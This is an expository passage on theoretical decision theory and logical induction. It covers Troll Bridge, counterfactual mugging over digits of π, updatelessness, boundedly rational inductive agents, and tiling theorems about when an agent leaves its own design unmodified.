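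This result assumes that the deductive process does not report explosions more readily than safe crossings, and that a gambler at a disadvantage is very unlikely to catch up with a much richer opponent. Diffractor was extremely confident of the second assumption but did not prove it. The modified algorithm is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on proved sentences. Diffractor says that every theorem in the original paper still holds for the modified algorithm, but calls it "horribly hacky".

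Diffractor later argued in *Musings on Exploration* that Troll Bridge is an unfair test because the troll punishes randomised experiments, which are a basic way to learn about causes. A similar troll could defeat most methods of learning by trial and error. Demski replies that an ordinary learner can get past such a troll if it starts out optimistic enough about crossing, whereas Troll Bridge defeats a logical reasoner whatever it believes at the start. On this view, the problem is to explain why the reasoner is certain that crossing is bad.

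### Counterfactuals as a separate kind of belief

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski rejects Diffractor's kind of solution as unprincipled. Respecting proofs more closely generally makes a reasoner harder to exploit, so it would be odd to respect them less just to cross one bridge. Demski proposes that a counterfactual belief about what would happen if the agent acted differs from a conditional probability, and that an agent should not compute one from the other.

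The proposal treats counterfactuals as subjective, much as many theorists treat probabilities. The probability axioms rule out certain combinations of beliefs without determining how likely rain is, and someone developing a theory of counterfactuals would likewise look for constraints instead of a single correct answer. One constraint is that if B would lead to A, and B happens, then A happens. An agent can therefore test a counterfactual belief about an action by taking the action.

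Demski argues that much more is needed. An agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, he argues, because otherwise a bookmaker can construct a Dutch book against it. But conditional expectations fail on Troll Bridge. Demski therefore proposes that the two should be equal in every situation that really arises, but can differ in situations that the agent only supposes.

To see how this blocks the proof, suppose an agent expects 10 from crossing and 5 from staying, both conditionally and counterfactually, and decides by the counterfactual values. Now suppose, as in step 1, it has a proof of C. Its conditional expectation for crossing drops to 0, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10. Under this assumption, the agent still crosses for a good reason and gets 10. Step 4 fails and Löb's theorem does not apply, so the agent never finds a proof of C. Its actual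 conditional expectation therefore stays at 10, equal to its counterfactual expectation.

It is much less clear how an agent would learn counterfactual beliefs that match its conditional ones. Demski considers a version of Newcomb's problem in which the small box contains 1 dollar. The large box contains 10 dollars if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take only the large box or both. Under a "physical" hypothesis, the prediction stays fixed whatever the agent does, so the expected payoff is 5 dollars for taking one box and 6 for taking both. Under a "logical" hypothesis, the prediction matches the action, so the payoffs are 10 dollars and 1 dollar. The logical hypothesis is correct about the payoff of whichever action the agent takes.

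Yet the logical hypothesis may never win. If the agent takes one box and gets 10 dollars, the physical hypothesis implies that taking both would have yielded 11. Bets on this counterfactual remain open because nothing can show what would have happened. If the physical hypothesis dominates the market, the price stays at 11, and traders who bet on 1 probably lose. With conditional bets, the market would refund all bets about taking both boxes, and traders who backed the logical hypothesis would profit from its correct forecast for taking one. The refunds would therefore help the correct hypothesis here, although they protect a false belief in the five-and-ten problem.

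Demski therefore wants conditional bets that are refunded in the usual way but whose prices need not follow a proof that the action leads to a bad outcome. An agent using them would probably still need a rule that makes it take actions it considers too unlikely. Demski had not constructed such bets, or any other complete version of the theory. The proposal also leaves counterfactual mugging unsolved, so even a finished version would need something like an earlier stage to make an agent pay Omega.

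### Testing advice by following it

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids beliefs about untaken actions. The agent faces a sequence of decision problems and learns only the reward, between 0 and 1, of the option it chooses. The theory does not define the rewards that the other options would have given.

The agent judges hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward for choosing it. The agent also gives its own estimate of the reward it will get. Two conditions make it a boundedly rational inductive agent. Its estimates must not, on average and in the long run, exceed its actual rewards. And if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations and found it wanting. The record of a hypothesis is the sum, over its tests, of

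reward − promise,

and the agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if this record falls without limit.

In the five-and-ten problem, a hypothesis can recommend the 10 and promise 1. It always keeps this promise, so its record is always 0, and the agent can reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimate is 1. To avoid overestimating, the agent has to receive 1 on average, so it takes the 10 in nearly every problem. Garrabrant's rich trader has no counterpart here, because a hypothesis can only make promises about the option it recommends and can't bet that another option is bad.

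Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every problem. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance in every round. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over all rounds, but the total paid out per round shrinks towards zero.

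Suppose one hypothesis always bids 0.5 for taking the 5, while the second hypothesis on the list promises 1 for taking the 10 but starts with no money. After four rounds the second has received about 0.52 and can outbid the first. It pays 0.52, receives 1, and can bid 1 from then on. If it were the hundredth on the list, it would need about 10^2171 rounds before it could outbid the first. The theory describes what happens eventually, as do the theorems about logical inductors.

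The theory also handles a problem in which the value of an option depends on the agent not choosing it. Option a always gives a reward of 0.5. Option b gives 1 if the agent's program chooses a, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the agent chooses a, the reward for b is 1, but the agent would have got 0 by switching to b. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose a almost every time, because only the rewards it receives matter. Most work on learning from trial and error instead measures regret, the difference between the rewards an agent receives and those it missed. No agent can keep its regret low in this problem without an independent source of randomness.

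In Newcomb's problem, the agent learns to take one box, provided that doing so reliably yields the million. The predictor therefore has to foresee the agent's tests as well as its usual choices, just as it must foresee exploration in policy selection. Testing can also be dangerous, as exploration can, because the agent must keep testing a hypothesis that keeps predicting a high reward for a disastrous action.

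Oesterheld and colleagues considered building their theory on logical inductors, but rejected the direct approach because of the problem with untaken actions that Garrabrant had identified. They conjecture that a logical inductor combined with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build one of their agents, but they do not want rationality to require randomising. Their criterion does not imply that an agent's beliefs become coherent in the limit, as a logical inductor's do, and they leave open whether a modified criterion could imply this.

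The theory also cannot replace an earlier stage when the agent faces Omega. It judges each choice by the reward in the same round, so the agent has no reason to pay once Omega asks it to.

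## Whether early beliefs describe a world where the fact is false

To pay Omega, an agent still needs the beliefs its inductor held before it settled the digit. At that time the inductor gave an odd digit some probability, and P_m( · | odd) contains what it expected in that case. No world exists where arithmetic is the same except that the 10,000th digit of π is odd, so these conditional probabilities don't describe one. Every correct program returns 8, so a world with an odd digit must contain a mistake somewhere in the calculation.

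The "worlds" in the definition of an inductor can contain such mistakes, because they only have to fit the theorems received so far. Suppose a program computes the digit in 1,000 steps and D_m contains the results of the first 400. Every world that fits D_m and makes the digit odd has a mistake in one of the last 600 steps, and nothing determines which one. As more results arrive, the mistake can be in fewer steps, and once the proof is complete, no remaining world makes the digit odd.

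It is safer to read P_m( · | odd) as a forecast of what else the inductor will find if the digit turns out to be odd. This forecast has some basis, because many other digits turned out to be odd.

### Two programs, one digit

How good the forecast is depends on which connections between facts the inductor has learned. Take the two programs that compute digits of π by different formulas. Let q be the price of "the first program returns an odd digit" and d the price of "the programs disagree about this digit". If the prices are roughly coherent, "both return an odd digit" costs at least q − d, so

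P(second odd | first odd) ≥ (q − d)/q = 1 − d/q.

The table uses invented prices for the 10,000th digit. The first row describes an inductor that has never compared the two programs, and the other rows describe one that has.

| Inductor and stage | q | d | P(second odd, given first odd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No comparisons, stage 300 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| With comparisons, stage 300 | 0.50 | 0.02 | At least 0.96 |
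| With comparisons, stage 6,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | At least 0.50 |
| With comparisons, stage 9,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Anything from 0 to 1 |

In the first row, the inductor treats the programs as unrelated. Supposing that the first returns an odd digit leaves the probability that the second does at 0.5, so two correct methods contradict each other in half of the imagined cases. In the second row, the supposition carries over to the other program. By stage 6,000 the inductor has nearly settled the digit. Its doubt about whether the programs agree is small, but half as large as its doubt about the digit, so the bound is weak.

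The usable stages therefore come after the inductor has learned that the programs agree and before it has learned the digit. The conditional probability is guaranteed to be at least 0.9 only if d is at most a tenth of q.

Such an interval always exists for sufficiently hard digits. The digits in positions Ack(n, n) are an example. The programs provably agree about each of them, so by provability induction d at stage n approaches 0 as n grows. If no efficient method predicts the digits, q approaches 0.5. Garrabrant and colleagues' version of provability induction for sums of prices (Theorem 4.5.4) implies that the prices of "both odd" and "first odd, second even" add up to nearly q. The second price approaches 0, so the first approaches 0.5 and the conditional probability approaches 1. For large n, the interval begins by stage n and lasts until traders can predict the digit, much later.

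The interval can disappear when the digits are easier to compute. A trader can compute the nth digit of π by stage n, so the theorems no longer keep q near 0.5 at that stage. For a single digit, such as the 10,000th, the theorems guarantee nothing at any particular stage. There may also be no interval if the programs are so unusual that the only way to find out whether they agree is to run both, since this also reveals the digit. If the second program is instead a copy of the first with its variables renamed, a short general proof shows that they agree, and the interval can begin before any trader has computed a digit.

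This example also shows how an inductor can have sensible beliefs about a false supposition, even though a false sentence implies everything. "If the first program returns an odd digit, so does the second" is a theorem for every n. "If the first program returns an odd digit, the second returns an even one" is also a theorem whenever the digit is even, but traders have no efficient way to pick out those cases. They can only learn patterns that hold across the whole family, so the inductor's beliefs about the cases where the supposition is false come from the half where it is true.

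### What to hold fixed

A forecast does not answer every counterfactual question. *counterfactuals thick and thin* points out that logical induction provides only a joint distribution (probabilities for combinations of facts), but this doesn't determine which facts to hold fixed.

Suppose both programs have returned even digits, and we ask what the second would have returned if the first had returned an odd one. If we hold the second program's output fixed, the programs would have disagreed. If we hold their agreement fixed, the second would also have returned an odd digit. For the inductor in the first row of the table, an even second digit and agreement between the programs each have probability 0.5 and are each independent of the first program's output, so its prices don't favour either answer. The inductor in the second row gives disagreement a probability of only 0.02, which favours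 holding the agreement fixed.

The post calls any such choice a "thin" counterfactual. A "thick" account, such as a causal model, also identifies the right choice, but according to the post nobody has formalised one for logical uncertainty. A commenter suggested holding the simpler fact fixed, but conceded that this depends on which facts we treat as basic. For example, we can define agreement in terms of the two outputs, or define the second output in terms of the first output and agreement.

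*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* gives a similar example, in which you and another person will both choose option A. If you learn that they will choose A, your choice seems to have no bearing on theirs. If you learn instead that they will choose the same as you, your choice seems to determine theirs, though both pieces of information are true. The post concludes that logical counterfactuals are more about an agent's knowledge than about the world, which fits Demski's view that each stage gives its own version of a problem.

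### Adding a false sentence to the axioms

Garrabrant and colleagues prove a general theorem called closure under conditioning (4.7.2). If a logical inductor's prices are conditioned on a sentence ψ at every stage, the result is a logical inductor for the original axioms plus ψ. The conditioned prices therefore converge, satisfy provability induction and have all the other guaranteed properties. The theorem also allows a growing list of added sentences, with stage n conditioned on the first n, as long as a program can produce the list efficiently.

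The proof converts a trader that exploits the conditional prices into one that exploits the original prices. It replaces each trade with a conditional bet that has no effect if ψ is false, like the bets in Garrabrant's five-and-ten construction.

Early prices can give conditional probabilities that make no sense. In an example from the paper, "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 on day 17 and ψ has a price of 0.01, which would make the probability of φ given ψ equal to 12. The paper's definition therefore caps conditional probabilities at 1. It also sets them to 1 when ψ has a price of 0, so "the second program returns an odd digit" and "the second program returns an even digit" would both be certain given ψ.

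The theorem does not require ψ to be consistent with the axioms, but it has no content when ψ contradicts them. If ψ is consistent with the axioms, its price stays above some positive number at all but finitely many stages, and the proof uses this to avoid dividing by numbers close to 0. If ψ contradicts the axioms, the deductive process refutes it at some stage, and from then on no world fits both the theorems and ψ. A trader exploits a market only if its gains grow without limit in the worlds that remain, so no trader can exploit the market, and any computable prices count as a logical inductor.

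"The 10,000th digit of π is odd" is a sentence of this kind, so the theorem gives no guarantee about P_m( · | odd). It also gives none for the stages before t, because its guarantees concern the long run and only finitely many stages come before t.

The theorem applies fully to a sentence that the axioms neither prove nor refute. Conditioning an inductor for Peano arithmetic on "Peano arithmetic is consistent" gives a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic with that sentence added as an axiom. Conditioning on the negation also gives a logical inductor, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the negation.

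Using a list of suppositions doesn't solve the problem of the false digit either. Stage n is conditioned on every sentence listed so far, so a single false one eventually makes the whole sequence meaningless. The result about the two programs avoids this by using a new supposition for each n and dropping it before anyone can refute it.

### A prior that already predicts π

Universal inductors, which receive no theorems, looked like a promising source of a logical prior because they are closed under conditioning. Each stage of a universal inductor is a true probability distribution over infinite bit strings, so its conditional probabilities need no artificial limit.

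If we assign mathematical sentences to the bits, we can condition a logical inductor's limit on the axioms of any consistent theory, so one prior works for Peano arithmetic, set theory and their alternatives. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the joint probability the limit assigns to the axioms of Peano arithmetic stays above some positive number as more of them are included. The universal semimeasure, an older standard for predicting bit strings that favours those produced by short programs, cannot be used this way because the joint probability it assigns to the axioms falls to 0.

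In Garrabrant's failed attempt at updatelessness, the agent has two parts. One deduces logical facts, and the other chooses a policy that assigns an action to every possible output of the first. To evaluate a policy, the second part computes expected utility over the bit strings in which the agent chooses that policy. It chooses before seeing any of the deduced facts, so it seems not to know the digit.

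The prior can predict a digit of π even without the axioms of arithmetic. The inductor's limit gives every finite string at least a fixed fraction of its probability under the universal semimeasure. A short program produces the binary digits of π, so the complete sequence has positive probability. Suppose this probability is 0.00100 and the first million digits have probability 0.00101. Then all the strings that match π for a million digits and then differ have a total probability of only 0.00001. An agent with this prior that has seen the first million digits is therefore 99% sure of all the rest.

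This is why Garrabrant's agent is updateless about theories but not about computations. A commenter defended the earlier work on theories as an analogy, saying that asking what an all-knowing oracle would output is like asking what a very long computation will output.

Diffractor's *Doubts about Updatelessness* starts from the same property of universal inductors. A commenter objected that no inductor could predict a digit too distant to compute efficiently. The 99% figure applies to the inductor's limit and to sufficiently late stages, while the objection applies to stage n, when the parity of the digit in position Ack(n, n) still has a probability near 0.5.

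### No clean way to change a digit

When the digit is odd, Omega has to predict how the agent would respond to an even one. Falsely telling a simulated agent that the digit is even is enough if the agent trusts the report, but an agent that can compute the digit may not trust it. To fool that agent, Omega would also have to change the results of its calculations.

Diffractor argues that there is no clean way to do this if the agent is a sufficiently advanced inductor:

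1. The inductor's traders include every efficient strategy, so they reach the digit by many routes. Some use standard algorithms and others use algorithms that nobody has invented yet. Some work on encrypted data, and some check their own work and report an error if anything has changed. Traders can even store digits in the price of an obscure sentence for other traders to read.
2. To change the digit consistently, Omega has to change all of these computations and everything connected with them. The changes spread until they affect all of mathematics.
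3. Omega could instead change only the computations it recognises as computing the digit. The simulated agent's beliefs then depend on which ones Omega misses.
4. Omega may therefore treat two inductors differently even if they have the same beliefs about the digit in reality. Suppose the digit is odd, and the richest traders in inductor A compute it by hidden routes. Omega's changes miss them, so the simulated A still believes that the digit is odd. Paying looks almost free, because A thinks that Omega will hardly ever ask. The simulated A pays, and the real A receives 100 dollars. In inductor B, the richest traders use standard algorithms. The changes convince the simulated B that the digit is even, so it refuses, and the real B receives nothing.
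5. Omega's reward thus depends on how an agent thinks as well as on what it does. Diffractor concludes that these problems are about controlling the computation a predictor runs, and not about caring what happens in impossible worlds.

Diffractor compares the situation to someone simulating what you would do if you believed the moon was about to hit the Earth. You probably cannot control that version of yourself, and it would be unreasonable to expect you to have a good policy for it.

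If the agent can compute the digit, its best response is to pay only when it detects that Omega has altered its beliefs. A commenter in an earlier discussion suggested that the agent could run an isolated search for proofs that connect the digit to as many other mathematical facts as possible. If the search finds a contradiction, the agent concludes that it is in a simulation and pays. Otherwise it refuses. If this test worked even against Omega, the agent would collect 100 dollars for every odd digit and never pay for an even one.

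### How accurate the early picture has to be

Diffractor's first two steps apply to an inductor that can already compute the digit. At stage 300 in the invented history, no trader has computed it by any method, so Omega has no results to change. The fourth step also assumes that the agents decide using their late beliefs. If A and B had chosen the policy "pay when asked" at stage 300, both would pay in the simulation, whatever their traders believed by then, and Omega would reward them equally. Diffractor accepts that policy selection can solve sufficiently hard cases, but does not consider the solution principled.

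Omega may not need to change anything. A commenter on *Doubts about Updatelessness* described a version in which everyone can take 10^5 computing steps now, too few to learn anything about the parity of the 10^10th digit of π, and 10^100 later, enough to compute it. Omega first sets p to its current probability that the agent will later pay 1 dollar, given that the digit is odd. If the digit turns out to be even, Omega gives the agent 10 dollars with probability p. If it turns out to be odd, the agent chooses whether to pay the dollar.

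An agent that predictably pays makes p close to 1 and has an expected gain of about

½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 4.50 dollars.

This Omega makes a conditional forecast while it still considers both parities possible, so it never imagines a world that it knows to be impossible. An inductor's early prices can provide such a forecast.

The agent may also need only a rough picture of the world where the fact is false. Choosing an algorithm in advance, as in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, amounts to betting on the digit's parity. To evaluate this bet, the agent needs the odds and the payoffs, but not a theory of how arithmetic would work if the digit were different.

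The estimated payoffs don't have to be accurate either. Let r be the probability that Omega pays the 100 dollars if the digit is odd. With the usual stakes and even odds, the policy of paying is worth 50r − 5 dollars, so it is better than refusing whenever r is above 0.1. An early stage that puts r at 0.4 when the true figure is 0.99 still makes the right choice.

Other offers depend on finer details. Suppose Omega asks for 10 dollars if the first program returns an even digit. If it returns an odd one, Omega gives 15 dollars to an agent that would have paid, but only after the second program has confirmed the result. The inductor that has never compared the programs gives "both odd" a probability of 0.25, so it values paying at

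0.25 × 15 − 0.5 × 10 = −1.25 dollars

and refuses. The inductor that has compared them gives "both odd" a probability of at least 0.48, so it values paying at 2.20 dollars or more and accepts. The early picture is good enough here only if the inductor has already learned the connection that the payoff depends on.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* sets a higher standard. It recommends erasing information until the remaining alternatives are perfectly consistent, and holds that there is no decision problem if this is impossible. The method works well for an agent's own choice. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor puts a million dollars in one box only if it expects an agent that sees the money to take just that box. An agent that sees the money can forget both that it sees it and what it decides, and then compare the agents it might be, all of which could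 exist. Those that take one box get 1,000,000 dollars and those that take both get 1,000.

Forgetting a digit of π is different, because an odd 10,000th digit contradicts arithmetic whether or not the agent knows it. The post also suggests replacing a function, wherever anything depends on it, with a similar one that gives a different output. But it does not specify how similar the new function must be, and Diffractor argues that nobody could make the replacement everywhere without changing the rest of mathematics.

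An early stage can use a false supposition as long as nobody has refuted it yet. A proposal based on proofs instead of prices relies on the same idea. It adds the false statement "the trillionth digit of π is odd" to Peano arithmetic and looks for a short proof of what the agent does. The enlarged theory is inconsistent, so for every action it eventually proves that the agent takes it. But short proofs of two different actions would give a short proof that the digit is even. If every proof that the digit is even is very long, the enlarged theory has short proofs for at most one action.

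## Why a later reasoner would follow an earlier stage

An agent following the earlier-stage rule already knows that the digit is even when it pays Omega. It pays because of a policy it chose at stage 300, when it knew much less. But a logical inductor comes to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists such self-trust among the marks of good reasoning. Someone thinking about a hard problem should expect their beliefs about it to become more accurate. If the later beliefs are better, it is unclear why the earlier ones should determine what the agent does.

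### Trusting later beliefs

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several results on what an inductor believes at stage n about its own prices at a later stage h(n). The results apply to sequences of sentences φ_1, φ_2, φ_3, … that a program can list efficiently, and they hold in the limit as n grows.

The current price of φ_n approaches the price that the inductor expects it to have at stage h(n), by the theorem of no expected net update (4.12.2). If the inductor thinks the later price of "the digit is even" is equally likely to be 0.98 or 0.02, the current price should be ½ × 0.98 + ½ × 0.02 = 0.50.

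The self-trust theorem (4.12.4) concerns what the inductor believes on the supposition that the later price will be high. Roughly, for any threshold p,

P_n(φ_n | P_h(n)(φ_n) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means that any shortfall vanishes as n grows. An inductor that now prices "even" at 0.50 should still give it a probability of at least about 0.95 on the supposition that its later price will be above 0.95.

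The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with a weight w. The weight is 0 while the later price is at most p, then rises steadily and reaches 1 at p + δ. Writing [φ_n] for a quantity that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 otherwise, the theorem is

E_n([φ_n] × w) ≳ p × E_n(w).

The gradual weight is necessary because of sentences such as "the price of this sentence at stage h(n) will be below 0.5". If the later price is 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so on that supposition the inductor should give it a probability near 0 rather than trust the later price. The theorem also gives little information about later prices that the inductor considers very unlikely, because if E_n(w) approaches 0, both sides of the inequality approach 0 and it holds whatever the inductor believes.

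### Same facts, different choices

Suppose that at stage 300 the agent expects to know the digit's parity by stage 9,000, and trusts what it will believe then. At both stages it believes that if "even" has a high price at stage 9,000, paying Omega will almost certainly lose 10 dollars and gain nothing. The only difference between the stages is how much weight the agent gives to each parity. At stage 300 it weights both equally, so the policy of paying is worth 45 dollars. At stage 9,000 it gives almost all the weight to even, so the policy is worth −8.90 dollars. The agent's self-trust is about which sentences are true, and it gives the agent no reason to choose its policy by the stage 9,000 value.

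For many other decisions, trusting later beliefs does mean using them to decide. Suppose the agent can bet 10 dollars on the digit's parity at even odds. If it bets at stage 300, its expected gain is zero. If it waits until one parity has a price of 0.98, its expected gain is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 = 9.60 dollars, and at stage 300 it already expects this. Omega's offer is different because what the agent receives if the digit is odd depends on what it would do if the digit were even.

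### The argument from stability

An agent that always acts on its latest beliefs can foresee at stage 300 that it will refuse to pay. It estimates that its current design is worth 0 dollars in this problem and that a design that pays is worth 45. It would therefore spend up to 45 dollars to rewrite itself, so its way of making decisions leads it to adopt a different one. An agent that already follows a policy chosen at an early stage has no such reason to change.

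According to *Doubts about Updatelessness*, the standard case for being updateless is that an agent changes how much weight it gives to each possible world as it learns, and some of its later choices are predictably bad by its earlier weights. Diffractor has doubts about this picture. To evaluate a policy, the agent imagines choosing it, which means giving weight 0 to every world where it chooses another policy and rescaling the rest. Even an updateless agent's weights therefore change once, which Diffractor finds inelegant.

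The argument gives only the earlier agent a reason to become one that pays. An agent that first hears of Omega at stage 6,000 has no such reason, because paying is worth −$7.80 at that stage. A later agent follows the early stage because its designer, or its earlier self, built it to do so.

### Looking before choosing

Diffractor's reply to the stability argument is that an agent can often do better by learning more before it commits itself. In ordinary decisions, free information never lowers the expected result, because the agent can always ignore it. Diffractor applies the same reasoning to policies. Let x be a fact that the agent may look up before choosing a policy, y the fact on which Omega bases its offer, and U(π, y) the utility of policy π. Then

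Σ P(x) × max_π E(U(π, y) | x) ≥ max_π Σ P(x) × E(U(π, y) | x),

where both sums run over the possible values of x. On the left the agent chooses after seeing x, and on the right it chooses before. The left side is at least as large because the best policy on the right is also available after every x.

This requires Omega to hold x fixed when it works out what the agent would have done if y had been different. The two-bit problem shows what happens otherwise. There, the agent can win 2 dollars or lose 1, depending on the final bit, and may first look at an auxiliary bit that matches the final bit 75% of the time. The table gives each policy's average result in dollars for two versions of Omega. When the final bit is 1 and Omega imagines that it was 0, the first version leaves the auxiliary bit as it is and the second sets it to 0 as well.

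| Policy | Omega keeps the auxiliary bit | Omega sets the auxiliary bit to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 1 | 0.625 | −0.125 |
| Pay only if the auxiliary bit is 0 | −0.125 | 0.625 |
| Never pay | 0 | 0 |

In the first version, an agent that looks first pays only after a 1, which is the best policy. In the second version, looking first lowers its average payoff. After seeing a 1, the agent can no longer affect what it would have done after a 0, so it refuses to pay. After a 0, paying is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 dollars, so it refuses then too. It averages 0 dollars, but it could have averaged 0.625 dollars by deciding beforehand to pay only after a 0.

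Even in the first version, an agent that chooses early can get 0.625 if its policy has a separate entry for each value of the auxiliary bit. Looking first is better only if the agent cannot make good use of the bit when it chooses its policy early. This can easily happen with a logical inductor because its early beliefs about what the bit implies may be poor.

### How late a stage to use

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates the same condition with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely. The agent watches some practice tosses before Omega makes the usual offer. Suppose there are ten practice tosses and all land tails, the side on which Omega asks for money. The probability that the next toss lands tails is then 11/12, or about 0.917, just above the threshold of 10/11.

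If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses it actually saw, paying is worth

(1/12) × 100 − (11/12) × 10 = −0.83 dollars,

so the agent should refuse. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses that the agent might have seen, the agent should pay whatever it saw, just as it would with a fair coin. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent acts on a piece of information exactly when Omega's reasoning about the alternative case also takes it into account.

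For an inductor, this suggests choosing the policy at the latest stage whose knowledge Omega holds fixed. If Omega changes the digit but keeps everything the inductor had learned by stage 3,000, the agent should choose at stage 3,000 instead of stage 300. The best stage depends on the predictor, so no single function f suits every problem. An ideal stage may also not exist, because the inductor may compute the digit before it learns some useful fact that Omega holds fixed.

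### Locked-in policies

An early choice can also restrict how the agent thinks later. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* considers an agent that chooses one policy for a whole series of actions. Its observations include the beliefs of an inductor that keeps running. Demski thinks such an agent would probably not want to replace its policy with another that runs about as fast, because it could instead use the inductor to predict what the other policy would do, and do that. A proof would probably need a limit on how long policies may run, and Demski does not give one.

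Such a result might not be very satisfying, because the agent cannot revise its policy. Suppose that at stage 300 it chooses the best of 100 policies, and that by stage 9,000 it could describe a much better one that was not on the list. The agent benefits from its extra thinking only if the original policy includes an instruction to look for better policies and imitate them. Demski would prefer an agent that can keep thinking about which policy to use and still not want to rewrite itself, but doubts that policy selection will lead to one.

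### When an agent leaves its own design alone

*Understanding Trust* looks for conditions under which an agent would not want to modify itself. In the paper's sense, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to make any of a specified set of modifications to the other, even if it could. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them trusts its later self, so that the properties repeat over time like tiles. *Seeking Collaborators* describes self-trust as the bottleneck for avoiding harmful self-modification.

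In the paper's model, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a certain way to certain other observations. Each such action has a double that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot can solder its own circuits or only pretend to. To find a policy's effective policy, we replace every self-modifying action with its double and write the forced responses into the policy.

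The first theorem is about UDT 1.1, an agent that chooses a whole policy at once using its prior. It assumes that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. A policy that rewrites the agent therefore has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which involves no rewriting, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For example, "rewrite myself so that I pay Omega" and "pay Omega" both have an expected value of 45 dollars.

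Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation determines every action, and there is no separate later decision for the agent to trust. They want results that follow the Vingean Principle, which requires allowing for a later self whose actions the agent cannot predict.

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it chooses its response to each observation separately, still using its prior, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and presses again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets 10 dollars for pressing green twice, 5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other press is red with probability q, pressing red is worth 5q dollars and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). It therefore presses red whenever q is above 2/3, even though it could gain by rewriting itself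 to press green both times.

The second theorem excludes these cases by assuming that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its individual actions also looks at least as good. Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes that it believes its decisions are good. Their third theorem uses five other assumptions:

1. Each self-modifying action forces one response to one other observation, and this response is not itself a self-modification.
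2. Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to do so when its policy already contains the forced response.
3. If the agent lets its procedure select one of two responses, it expects to do at least as well as with the best specific pair.
4. The agent is certain that the response it would choose separately is also the one it would choose if it picked both responses together.
5. The agent is certain that it follows its decision rule, though it need not know which actions the rule will select.

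Under these assumptions, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Any modification is worth the same as some pair of responses, so it is worth no more than the best pair. If the agent doesn't modify itself, it will follow its own procedure, which it expects to do at least as well as the best pair.

The third assumption is demanding. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move you will make. They describe all their results as mathematical sketches.

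### Extending the results to logical uncertainty

None of these theorems covers logical uncertainty. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a similar result holds for agents based on logical induction, but they identify several obstacles. One is that an inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. Another is that a sentence stating every price at stage n is far longer than any sentence that has a price at that stage. This is a problem because thinking changes an inductor's prices without any new observation, so the agent's policy has to respond to the whole list of prices.

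Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction deals with this by adding prices for such long sentences. On the supposition that the next price list is Q, the current probability of φ must equal the price of φ in Q. The current price must also be the average over all the possible lists:

P_n(φ) = Σ P_n(the next list is Q) × Q(φ).

The agent then moves to the next stage by an ordinary update on which list came up. This gives it the kind of prior that Garrabrant found missing in 2017. But the prior can still be foolish. For example, an inductor can meet these requirements by being certain that its prices will never change, so that every actual change has probability 0. Demski and colleagues suggest further constraints, including that belief in a general statement should carry over to each particular case. Demski and Martín Soto tried related constraints in 2023, but the resulting version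 of updateless decision theory was not very good and did not lead to a tiling theorem.

*Communication & Trust* (2025) later relaxes some of the assumptions. According to Demski's *understanding trust project update*, it drops the separate class of self-modifying actions whose effects are certain, and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

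*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* addresses logical uncertainty more directly. It allows the agent's confidence in its own procedure to fall short of the third assumption by ε, and shows that the agent then prefers self-modification by at most ε. It combines Eisenstat's construction with the boundedly rational inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test advice by following it, and argues that the average shortfall approaches zero. One version of the result requires the agent's response to one observation to carry no information about its response to another. Another version drops this requirement but requires the agent to commit to trying every pair of responses infinitely often, at a rate that falls towards zero.

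Both versions assume that the agent's estimates come to match the actual rewards, which is a large part of what a theory of logical uncertainty would have to establish. Each modification can still change only one response. The results are also about long-run averages, so they do not determine whether an agent sticks to a particular early choice, such as paying Omega.

Demski has since moved away from updateless agents. In *Abram Demski*, a profile for the research mentoring programme MATS, Demski describes giving less priority to perfecting decision theory and instead studying trust between two logical inductors that update in the ordinary way. One represents human scientific and philosophical progress, and the other progress in AI.
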